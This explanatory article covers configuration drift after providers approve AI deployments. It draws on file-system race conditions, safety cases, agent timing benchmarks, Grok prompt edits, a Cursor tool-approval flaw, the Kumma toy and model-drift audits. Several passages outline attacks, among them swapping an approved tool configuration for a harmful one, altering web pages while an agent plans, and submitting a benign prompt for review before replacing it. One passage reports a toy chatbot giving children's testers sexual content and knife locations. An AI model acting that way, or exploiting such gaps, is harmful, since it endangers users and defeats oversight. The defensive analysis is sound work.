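# Time-of-check to time-of-use drift in verified AI deployment configurations

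## What is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and how does it arise in AI deployments?

A time-of-check to time-of-use gap, or TOCTOU gap, is the interval between checking something and relying on the result, during which the thing can change. The term comes from computer security, where it describes a common flaw in programs that handle files. A similar gap opens when one company approves another company's use of its artificial intelligence (AI) model and then leaves that approval in effect.

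The provider is the company that trains or serves the model and sets the conditions for its use. The integrator is the business that builds a product on that model and offers it to its own users. The deployment configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the integrator gives the model ahead of each user's messages), the safeguards (filters, refusal rules, age checks and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use), the product's tools and settings, the model version, and the product's users. In an onboarding check, the provider reviews this configuration before granting access or allowing a launch.

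In a hypothetical case, a small company builds a homework helper for adults who have gone back to college. In January the provider approves the product after confirming that the system prompt limits the helper to coursework, the content filter is set to strict, and every user is over eighteen. In March a developer loosens the prompt because users have complained that the helper will only discuss the assignment. In April a colleague lowers the filter to moderate because it keeps blocking questions about reproductive biology and the history of genocide. In June the sales team signs up a group of secondary schools, and thirteen-year-olds start to log in. In July the provider's file still lists a narrow prompt, a strict filter and an adult audience, although none of these is accurate any longer.

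Nobody lied to the provider. Each change had a decent reason, and a reviewer who saw it alone might well have let it pass, since adults can probably cope with a moderate filter and children might be safe enough behind a strict one. Those reasons don't cover children using a chattier helper behind a moderate filter, and nobody has reviewed that product. Any departure from the checked configuration, deliberate or not, is configuration drift. The exposure window is the time between a change that invalidates the check and the discovery of that change. For the homework helper, it has been open since June at the latest.

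### The flaw in its original form

The problem is about as old as shared computers. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, trace the first description to 1974, when a writer named McPhee pointed out that someone could deliberately change the variables behind a validity check before the operation that depended on it. (The extra T in their title is an older spelling of the acronym.) The textbook example comes from Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. It concerns Unix, a family of operating systems on which some programs run with the powers of root, the administrator account, even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that the user names. It should write there only if the user could have done so without root's help, and so the programmer puts a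 permission check before the write:

1. The program calls a function named access on the file name /tmp/X. The operating system looks up the file behind that name and reports that the user may write to it.
2. Before the program's next instruction runs, the user deletes /tmp/X and creates a link of the same name that leads to the system's password file.
3. The program calls open on /tmp/X. The operating system looks the name up afresh, arrives at the password file and opens it with root's powers.
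4. The program writes the user's data into the password file.

The answer in step 1 was correct, but it concerned a different file. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw. Tsafrir and colleagues cite a count of 20 security advisories on such races between 2000 and 2004, 11 of which described a way for an attacker to gain root access. The Linux manual page that Debian distributes still warns that checking a file this way before opening it "creates a security hole".

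Bishop and Dilger divide the flaw into a programming condition, in which the program relies on an assumption created by an earlier step, and an environmental condition, in which someone else can invalidate that assumption in the interval. These can be split further into three conditions. The check applies to a name rather than the contents behind it, time passes between check and use, and someone can change what the name refers to. If any one of these is missing, the attack fails. For example, when Unix opens a file, it issues a file descriptor, a handle bound to the file itself, so nobody can redirect it by changing names. Similarly, if /tmp/X were in a directory that the user could not alter, the interval would do no harm.

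Their paper also contains a small lemma that carries over to AI products. Let w(I, x) stand for "an untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I". Then for a path with several parts,

w(I, a/b/c) = w(I, a) or w(I, b) or w(I, c).

The whole path is only as reliable as its least reliable part. A deployment configuration also has several parts (prompt, filter, tools, model version, audience), and a change to any part that the approval relied on can invalidate approval of the whole.

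Computer security has four standard remedies:

- Check and use in a single step, so that no interval exists.
- Lock the object before the check and hold the lock until the use is over.
- Check again at the moment of use.
- Record every change in between, so that someone can trace a bad use afterwards.

MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that a program must take the lock before the check, or it may lock something other than what it checked. It also warns that shortening the interval between check and use makes an attack harder but "will not fix the problem". The entry's most basic advice is to leave the check out, since a check that cannot guarantee anything about the later use gives a false sense of security.

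Repeated checking can be weaker than it looks. In 2004 Dean and Hu proposed repeating the check so that an attacker would have to win K races in a row. If the chance of winning one race is p, the chance of winning all K is p to the power K. With p at one in ten and K at seven, an attacker succeeds once in ten million attempts. A year later Borisov and colleagues broke the scheme. As Tsafrir and colleagues recount, they gave the program a file name that led through a deep maze of directories, which slowed it down and let the attacker see which step it had reached. That raised p to nearly 1, so repeating the check gave little extra protection. The calculation holds only if the attacker cannot tell when each check is coming. Tsafrir's group later built a version that withstands mazes.

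### From a file to a deployment

An onboarding check meets all three conditions. The provider's approval is attached to a name (a customer account, a product title, or the key the integrator's software uses to call the model), not to the wording of the prompt or whether the filter is on. Time starts to pass on the day of approval. The integrator can also change most of the configuration at any time, often without the provider's involvement. Each request the provider serves because of the approval corresponds to opening the file, so by July millions of uses may depend on a single check made in January.

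*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that the rules for changing access are at least as important as the rules that state who has access today. To find out whether a user named O'Hara can access file X, one must ask whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change the list, and whether O'Hara can change who may change the list. Similarly, a provider that checks only whether a filter is on doesn't learn who can switch it off or who would notice. The paper also describes the problem an owner faces when withdrawing permission while someone is using a file. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may cause serious disruption. A provider that discovers the homework helper's drift in the middle of a school term faces much the same problem.

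The analogy strains in places, though, and the differences affect which remedies make sense.

The most obvious difference is the length of the gap. The attacker in the file example has to act within milliseconds, and for years engineers took some comfort from that. An integrator can change the filter at any time in the following six months. But a gap of months also leaves time for remedies that would be far too slow inside an operating system, such as an emailed notice of change or a quarterly review.

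Often there is no attacker either. Defences for file systems assume a hostile user, but the homework company might well have reported all three changes if anyone had told it which ones mattered. Some integrators will act in bad faith, submitting a harmless prompt for review and replacing it the next day. Both kinds of integrator can end up running a configuration that nobody reviewed, but a duty to report changes helps only with the honest ones.

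What the provider checks may also be a judgement, such as "safe enough for adult students", which depends on the reviewer and on what the reviewer knows about current methods of misuse. The access function, by contrast, returns yes or no, takes very little computation to run again, and gives the same answer about the same file with the same permissions. A judgement can become outdated even if the configuration is locked, for instance when somebody publishes a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets round a model's refusals). Conversely, correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes the configuration without affecting the judgement. Reviews of AI deployments therefore use the notion of a material change, one large enough that the earlier approval can no longer be relied on without a new review. File systems have little need for this notion because a program can repeat the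 check.

### What a safety case takes for granted

The gap matters most when other conclusions depend on the earlier check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models adopt safety cases, a practice from nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Developers typically prepare one before a large decision, such as a launch.

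Suppose the provider writes a safety case for the homework helper, with the main claim that the product will not give users detailed instructions for self-harm. This claim depends on two others, that the filter stops nearly all such requests on its strict setting and that the integrator keeps it on that setting. A test report supports the first, and it can stay valid for as long as the filter software and the methods of evading it stay the same. The onboarding record from January supports the second, but it only shows the setting at that time. To apply the safety case in July, the provider has to rely on an unwritten assumption that the setting hasn't changed since. The evidence about the setting still dates from January, even if the safety case itself is newer.

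A rough calculation shows how quickly such an assumption can fail. If an integrator has a 5% chance each month (an invented figure) of turning its filter down, and never turns it back up, the chance that the assumption still holds after six months is 0.95 to the power 6, or about 74%. A provider with a thousand such integrators should then expect the claim to be false for about 265 of them, and could not tell which ones from its January records.

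Writers on safety cases address this problem. Buhl and colleagues want each case to state its scope: what the system is, which changes the case already covers, which changes require an updated case, what it assumes, and how long it holds (they give two years as an example). They also want the case updated at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak. If a case relies on a refusal technique having a certain success rate, the developer should keep measuring that rate after launch. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise calls for a record of how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers.

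In practice, safety cases can leave open when they must be reviewed. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 model on the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company expected its argument to hold "into the near future", which sets no date or triggering event for a new review. The reviewers could not establish whether the document had informed the decision to release the model or was a piece of research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on AI safety cases more broadly for building its arguments around the moment of deployment instead of the whole life of a system.

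A further difficulty arises when two companies share the work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* gives a worked example in which a company called RobotCorp builds a software-writing agent on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for its own configured version and treats the model, as supplied, as part of the surroundings. This division of labour is sensible, but a provider's safety case for the same product would treat RobotCorp's configuration as part of the surroundings, so each company's argument would depend on a component that the other controls and can alter.

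*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of interacting AI agents, calls for new certification after any change to resources, model, prompt or rule. That requirement would have caught the homework helper's new prompt in March, but it might not have caught the move into schools, since the list does not mention users. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robotics paper, is less strict. It says that earlier safety claims do not all lapse on the day of deployment, but "none of them is self-renewing". It seems right to treat an onboarding check the same way. January's approval is still evidence in July, but it is weaker evidence, and only a new check can restore its strength.

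### The same gap in seconds

AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools or operating a web browser, have the same flaw on a much shorter timescale. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and identifies four root causes, one of which is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". This pattern includes permissions that last beyond the subtask a user granted them for, tools that an agent's software validates only at registration, and files or web pages that change after an agent has read them. Two of the papers measure this last kind directly.

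In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from an existing set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, chat, travel and office accounts. They removed tasks built for a different kind of attack and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since a gap needs both a check and a use. They reviewed the remaining 66 by hand and found 56 in which one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged.

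They then tried three defences on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage check-then-act plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans. Fusing two tools into one cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the chat environment. With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These figures count vulnerabilities, not successful attacks. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a better planner would face the same interval between one call and the next.

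*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on fourteen cases, nine on purpose-built pages and five on real websites. The cases included hostile pages. An agent looks at a page and spends several seconds working out what to do before it clicks, and the page may change during that time. In some cases, a pop-up covered the button the agent was about to press. In others, the page's contents changed. For example, a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit had decided to buy it. In a third group, a one-time password or a puzzle expired before the agent could submit it.

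All ten agents failed the changed-content and expiry cases. Three withstood the layout changes because they acted on named page elements instead of screen coordinates, so a click either reached the intended button or failed. Like a file descriptor, this method binds an action to the right object but doesn't protect against changes to the object's contents. The homework helper has the same problem, because the account is still the one the provider approved but its contents have changed.

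Jiang and colleagues put the condition for a vulnerability formally. Write s_c for the state of the page at the check, s_u for its state at the use, and Bind(a, s) for the element or value that an action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The page must have changed, and the change must alter what the action means. A material change to a deployment configuration has the same two parts, but people have to judge the second.

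As a remedy, they had software monitor the page while the agent was planning and check the recorded changes just before each click. Any relevant change stopped the action and alerted the user. They tested this on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, running each of the fourteen cases ten times. The failure rate dropped from 100% to zero, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning about page changes in the system prompt made no measurable difference. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and a harmless advertisement that refreshes itself can also stop the agent. The method still leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning beforehand.

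Closing the gap completely would require help from the browser. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could submit each action with a precondition, and the browser would perform the action only if the precondition still held. A provider could in principle do the same with an integrator's requests, serving them only while the configuration matched the approved one. Cryptographic hashes and attestation make this partly feasible for a prompt or a filter setting, but they are less useful for detecting that a user is thirteen.

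## What changes after a configuration has been verified?

The homework company in the earlier example changed its own prompt, filter and customers. Other people can change a configuration too. An employee may edit the prompt without permission, an attacker may swap a file, the provider may update the model, and the users may differ from those the reviewer expected. Who makes a change affects who else learns of it. A developer who edits a prompt on purpose can be required to report the change, but a company can't report a change it doesn't know about.

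Most of these changes have public examples, but the sample is skewed. A change usually becomes public only when someone outside the company notices it, which is more likely when the product is famous or its answers are shocking.

### Three edits to one prompt

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Its maker, xAI, is both provider and integrator because it trains the model and runs the product, so no second company reviews Grok's prompt. Three changes to that prompt made the news in 2025.

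In February, users found a line in Grok's public system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it in the belief that it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), the company removed the line once people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, because the prompts were open. That is a fair point about detection, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to ask who can change any access list. The same question applies to the system prompt, which one employee at xAI was able to change.

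The second change came at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May. Somebody modified the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things, such as why business software is hard to replace. xAI's statement the next day, which VentureBeat printed in full, called the modification unauthorised and admitted that someone had bypassed the company's code review for prompt changes. The review process had presumably approved the earlier prompt, but it did not control which prompt the bot ran. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person or explain how they had bypassed the review.

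xAI made the third change itself on 7 July, instructing Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. An update two months earlier had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. Users complained that the answers had moved to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the next day, in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, traced the shift to the new prompt.

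From outside the company, these three edits look similar. Each added or altered a few sentences, took effect without a new model, and changed what a very large audience read. Software that compared the running prompt with an approved copy would have flagged all three, but a person would still have had to find out which ones the company had authorised.

The exposure windows in May and July lasted only about a day because Grok answers in public, where thousands of people can compare its replies. Users of a homework helper see only their own conversations. If its prompt had contained a strange instruction, a student might have found the answers odd and closed the chat, and the provider might not have found out for months.

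### An approval that stuck to a name

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, had a flaw of the same kind. Cursor can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When a programmer opened a project containing a tool configuration, the editor asked whether to trust it. *CVE-2025-54136*, an account of the flaw by the security company Check Point, explains that the editor asked only once and tied the approval to the configuration's name, not its contents. Someone with access to a shared project could therefore get a harmless configuration approved and later replace its contents with something harmful, and the colleague who had approved it would see no warning.

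Check Point told Cursor's developers about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and they fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes for that version did not explicitly mention the flaw, so Check Point ran its own tests to confirm the fix. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* gives the flaw's severity score as 7.2 out of 10. Neither account mentions a real attack.

Since the fix, any edit to an approved configuration, even an extra space, triggers a new approval request. That seems right for a file that can run commands on a programmer's computer. It would work less well for a system prompt that somebody tidies every week, because people who see the same request over and over tend to click yes.

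Tool operators can also make changes, usually for ordinary reasons. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as calendar search, to a model, and a public registry lists many of these servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of them, found that 40.6% of those with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. In 4.2% of cases, the server's address had moved to a different host, and there was no mechanism for notifying software already using it. These figures exclude changes to tool definitions, the descriptions a model uses to understand what each tool does, because the registry does not keep versions of them.

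*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools in servers' first and latest releases. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Over twelve weeks, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Most of this is probably routine maintenance. But if the homework helper uses an outside tool to look things up, its behaviour may depend on a description that a stranger rewrites, and the homework company and the provider might not find out.

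### The bear that came back

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a US$99 teddy bear called Kumma that let children talk to a language model through a speaker inside it. On 13 November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), which included tests of four toys with chatbots. During the tests, Kumma discussed sexual fetishes in detail and told the testers where to find knives and matches.

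FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn its whole range of AI toys and begun an internal safety audit, in a report carried by CP24 (2025). OpenAI, whose GPT-4o was the bear's default model, suspended FoloToy's access. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the suspension to NPR. In a fuller statement quoted by 80 Level, OpenAI said that its ban on endangering or sexualising minors applies to every developer and that "we monitor and enforce" its policies, but this suspension came after the consumer group's report.

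None of these accounts mentions OpenAI reviewing Kumma before the bear went on sale, so Kumma can't serve as an example of a product that drifted from what its provider had approved. The case is more useful for what happened after the suspension, when FoloToy carried out its own check.

After that week-long audit, FoloToy said it had reviewed and tested its safety modules and strengthened its content moderation, and it put the bear back on sale in late November. It is unclear which model the bear then used. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the options in the web portal where customers choose the bear's model. South China Morning Post, citing FoloToy's website, reported instead that the bear now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. *AI teddy back on the market* (2025),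 an AFP news agency report carried by The Star, did the same. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had officially restored access.

Both reports could be right, since the portal offered a choice of models. A parent who read that the bear had passed an audit still could not have known which model FoloToy had audited. If the company replaced GPT-4o during the same week, as Landymore suspects, it was testing a product whose most important part it had just replaced.

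The portal also lets customers change the configuration themselves. In the consumer group's tests, the sexual material came from GPT-4o, while the advice about knives, pills and matches came from a model made by the French company Mistral. Two children with the same bear could face different risks depending on which option a parent had picked from the portal's menu. An approval of "Kumma" would have to cover every option on that menu or list the ones it excludes.

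### When the users are different people

In March 2026 the same consumer group found more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as running on leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Most large AI companies set a minimum age for their own chatbots, but developers who build products on the same models often face no similar restriction. A ten-year-old who may not use a model on the provider's website can therefore use it through a toy.

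The group also signed up as a developer to see what providers would ask. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than fifteen minutes on each.

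Anthropic's check on the audience can go out of date because it relies on an answer that describes a plan on the day of sign-up. A provider that asks nothing about the audience has no such check.

Public reports of cases like the homework helper's, in which children start using a product after a provider has reviewed it for adults, are hard to find, although it seems this could easily happen. One likely reason is that the prompt, filter and model version can all stay the same when the audience changes, so a developer would find nothing in the change history. Theft of an integrator's access key would have a similar effect, since strangers would then use the model under an approval meant for the integrator's customers. In both cases, the evidence is in who uses the product and what they ask it, and the integrator usually knows more about that than the provider does.

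### How often prompts change, and who writes it down

Companies rarely say how often they edit their prompts. Open-source projects are the best substitute because they keep a public history of every file. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) began with 61,448 prompts from projects on GitHub. After removing fragments and little-used projects, the study traced the prompts in the remaining 1,568 projects up to August 2024. It found 1,262 distinct changes in 243 of these projects, an average of about five in each. The true number is probably higher, since developers often build a prompt from pieces scattered through the code, which the dataset captured poorly.

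Of the 942 edits developers made to the content of prompts, 60% changed the instructions and constraints on how the model should carry out its task, and only two changed the sentence stating the task. The homework helper changed in a similar way, since it still helped with homework in July but had different limits. A provider that checks only whether a product still does the task in its description would miss most of these edits. Many changes would not have mattered, though. About a third of all changes affected only wording, layout or spelling, and some of the others added constraints.

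Developers kept poor records of their prompt changes. Tafreshipour and colleagues looked at 931 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach when they save a change, for changes that included a prompt edit. Only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". The other 62, fewer than 7% of the total, explained what had changed or why. An integrator with records like these could not reliably tell its provider what it had changed since January.

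The researchers also tried to test whether the edits had worked as intended. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, they could run suitable tests in only seven. Most of the others had no test for the part of the program that calls the model, or built their prompts from data that the researchers could not reconstruct. These were open-source projects from 2024 and earlier, and nobody outside them required them to keep records. A bank or a hospital may well keep better records today.

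Anthropic publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude chatbot, which is rare for a large company. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) measured how much these prompts changed between versions from July 2024 to May 2026. Across twelve releases for the Sonnet line of models, each prompt differed from the previous one by an average of 1,319 words, counting both additions and removals. For the larger Opus models, the average was 1,424. These totals count a replaced word twice, once as removed and once as added, but the turnover is still large for prompts that average about 3,000 words in the most recent releases.

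The published text may also be only part of what the model receives. Patsakis and colleagues compared five official prompts with leaked versions for the same models and found the leaked ones 6.6 times as long on average. Most of the extra text was instructions for using tools. Safety rules took up 34.5% of the official prompts and 8.9% of the leaked ones. Nobody has verified the leaks, and in one of the five pairs only 38% of the official text appeared in the leaked version, so these figures are rough. If they are approximately right, a reviewer who approved the published prompt would have missed most of what the model receives, and the part they read would have had a higher share of safety rules than the whole.

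Leaks are also unreliable evidence of how a prompt changed. One series of leaked Claude prompts shows about 15,000 words of turnover per step, more than ten times the official figure. Patsakis and colleagues treat this as a sign that the leaked copies are unreliable, not as evidence of what Anthropic changed. A provider that reconstructed an integrator's history from copies collected at different times could have the same problem.

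Prompts are also getting longer, which makes each new review more work. In *AISPA* (2026), an audit of the system prompts of 88 products, the average length rose from about 9,000 characters for products from 2024 to more than 30,000 for those from 2025. The number of instructions that protect users rose from 15 to 38 per prompt. The products differ between the two periods, so these figures don't measure how much any single prompt grew. The audit also found at least one problematic instruction in 38.6% of the products, often alongside protective ones.

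### When the integrator changes nothing

A configuration can go out of date even if nobody at the integrator changes it. Web addresses, dates and model names written into the prompt may stop being correct. Patsakis and colleagues counted these in the prompts in their collection, and one prompt for an Anthropic agent contained fifteen different model names and six different web addresses. More often, the cause is a change to the model itself, which the integrator reaches only through a name sent with each request.

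Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit of such a model stays true. In the test, an imaginary venture capital fund asks a model to read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, decide whether to invest, and name an amount in euros. The 216 profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university, and covered every combination of two genders, six origins, three names per gender and origin, two levels of university prestige and three countries. Each model judged every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and on 18 and 19 October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. Most of the calls came in October, when Facchini added five more pitches to test whether the results depended on the kind of business.

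The first round covered four models. A year later, Facchini could repeat the audit on only one. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. OpenAI still served GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, but in October 2026 it announced that it would shut the model down in January 2027.

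The main result concerns what Facchini calls the elite-education premium. This is the extra money that a model gives to a founder from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over an otherwise identical founder from the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Facchini measures it with Cohen's d, a standard way to express the size of a difference:

d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for the others) / standard deviation of the amounts

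For GPT-4.1, d fell from 0.47 in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026, and the gap in money shrank from about €17,000 to about €13,000. The prompts were identical, character for character, so they did not cause the change. In a repeat five weeks later, d was 0.38, which suggests that d does not usually vary by as much as 0.10 between runs.

To test whether GPT-4.1 had changed between the two dates, Facchini compared nine effects: the education premium, the effect of gender, five effects of origin and two of the university's country. A joint test of all nine gave p = 0.005, meaning that if nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 200 attempts.

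The evidence for each individual effect is weaker. If every call counts as a separate observation, the drop in the education premium is significant even after the Holm correction for multiple tests (p = 0.029). But the study used only 36 founder names, and its conclusions are meant to apply to founders in general. With names as the unit, the same drop has a corrected p of 0.585, and none of the nine changes is significant. Even the largest, the disappearance of a premium for French names, has a p of 0.131. The overall pattern of bias seems to have changed, but the specific changes cannot be reliably identified from the data. A further test rules out a large shift (0.20 or more) in the education premium.

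The first round has two other weaknesses. Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model answered, so the identification of GPT-4.1 rests on the code that sent the requests. Facchini also developed most of the theory and hypotheses after collecting the data from the first two rounds, and describes the comparison as a consistency check, not a confirmatory test.

### Version drift and product drift

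Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can change what a model name returns. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for instance through different infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name or removes it. Outputs alone cannot show which happened to GPT-4.1, so Facchini claims only that the name returned something different.

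Providers' own documents describe both version drift and product drift. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. On 1 July 2026, after the Fable line had been unavailable for nearly three weeks, Anthropic restored Fable 5 with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but a new safety filter. Both are examples of version drift. Product drift occurred on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog but not in the model's responses, so an integrator that never read the changelog would have continued using the old name but received a different model.

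Facchini coded 43 passages from the documents of six companies to find out how much warning integrators can expect. The companies promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a generally available model.

| Company | Notice promised | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
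| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 remains in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Documents give only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice their policies promise. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Providers can also edit the documentation containing these promises at any time. None of the public contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes to it, though large customers may negotiate better terms in private. Facchini classified the passages alone, with help from a language model, so nobody has independently checked the classification.

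New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period in the table. An employer could commission an audit in January and learn in March that the tool's model will be retired in June. The audit would still be valid in December, even though the tool would by then be running on a different model.

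### What the audit was tied to

Some behaviour can persist when the model changes. Facchini found that the education premium was positive in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five providers and every date. On the six pitches in October, it was positive in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from a single OpenAI model. Current language models in general seem to prefer elite universities, perhaps because they learn from similar data.

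The bias toward elite founders varied a good deal in size and form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its 2026 successor, the gap in the funding rate was 33 points, while the gap in the amount had fallen to about €9,000. An auditor who repeated only the test of funding amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two thirds, when most of it had moved into the decision about whom to fund. The measurements were a year apart, so the new model may not account for the whole difference, but an integrator would have faced the combined effect regardless.

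Facchini uses these results to build a theory of evidence anchoring, in which an audit's value as evidence over time depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The education premium belongs to the class, but each audit result refers to one model, which the provider can alter or retire. The evidence can therefore expire while the bias persists, and the organisation that relies on the audit can't tell when this happens. Facchini proposes that auditors test a property across a provider's successive models, so that the result survives a replacement, or that providers be required to give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable, and identify in every response the model that produced it.

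Onboarding checks fit this theory less well, because two companies share control. Suppose the homework company tested its product thoroughly in January and changed nothing afterward. In April the provider changes a default setting, and the product starts answering questions it used to refuse. This time every entry in the provider's file is still correct, but the approval has lost some of its support, because the January tests measured the prompt and filter with a model that behaved differently. Only the provider was in a position to know about the change.

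Such changes can begin and end within days. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions about US government policy twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, collecting 16,500 judgments. The answers drifted slowly for most of the month, but three changes in the services shifted them with little or no sign in the chat window. Mistral's answers shifted when its interface changed in the middle of the month, and they stayed different until the end. Two configurations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before the company released Opus 5.5.

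The third change was in Claude Sonnet 5, which usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff. On six days in September it gave August 2026 instead, and its judgments differed on exactly those days. Vasilyev used the consumer chat services, where the company controls the system prompt and tools as well as the model, so an integrator that calls a fixed version directly may see fewer such changes.

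However, a model's behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also records such a shift, but its data could not show the cause. By comparison, the researchers found no drift in Claude models when they sent identical prompts two to four weeks apart. Even then, only 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers agreed.

The result of a check can also depend on the day it is run. Sonnet's six unusual days were 18 to 21 September and 23 to 24 September, so anyone who tested it only on the 22nd would have seen the usual model.

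## Can testing a product's outputs reveal that its configuration has changed?

The easiest way to re-verify a product is to ask it questions. At approval, the provider sends the product a fixed list of test questions and stores the answers. Later, it sends the same list again and compares the new answers with the stored ones. The provider needs no access to the prompt or the filter and can pose as an ordinary user.

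A language model rarely answers the same way twice, because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The tester therefore has to decide whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance. Suppose the tester asks the homework helper one borderline question twenty times in January, and it refuses eighteen times. In July it refuses eleven times out of twenty. If nothing had changed, the labels "January" and "July" on the forty answers would be arbitrary. In a permutation test, the tester shuffles those labels thousands of times and counts how often the two groups differ by seven refusals or more. That happens in about 3% of shuffles, a share called the p-value. A tester who had decided beforehand to act on any p-value below 5% would now investigate.

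Statisticians call any comparison of this kind a two-sample test, and Facchini's audits of GPT-4.1 a year apart were one example. The quality of such a test depends on its false alarm rate, which is how often it flags an unchanged product, and its power, which is how often it flags a changed one. Testers can easily count refusals, but to compare free text they must first choose which number to compute from the answers. Recent methods differ mainly in that choice.

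### Comparing whole answers

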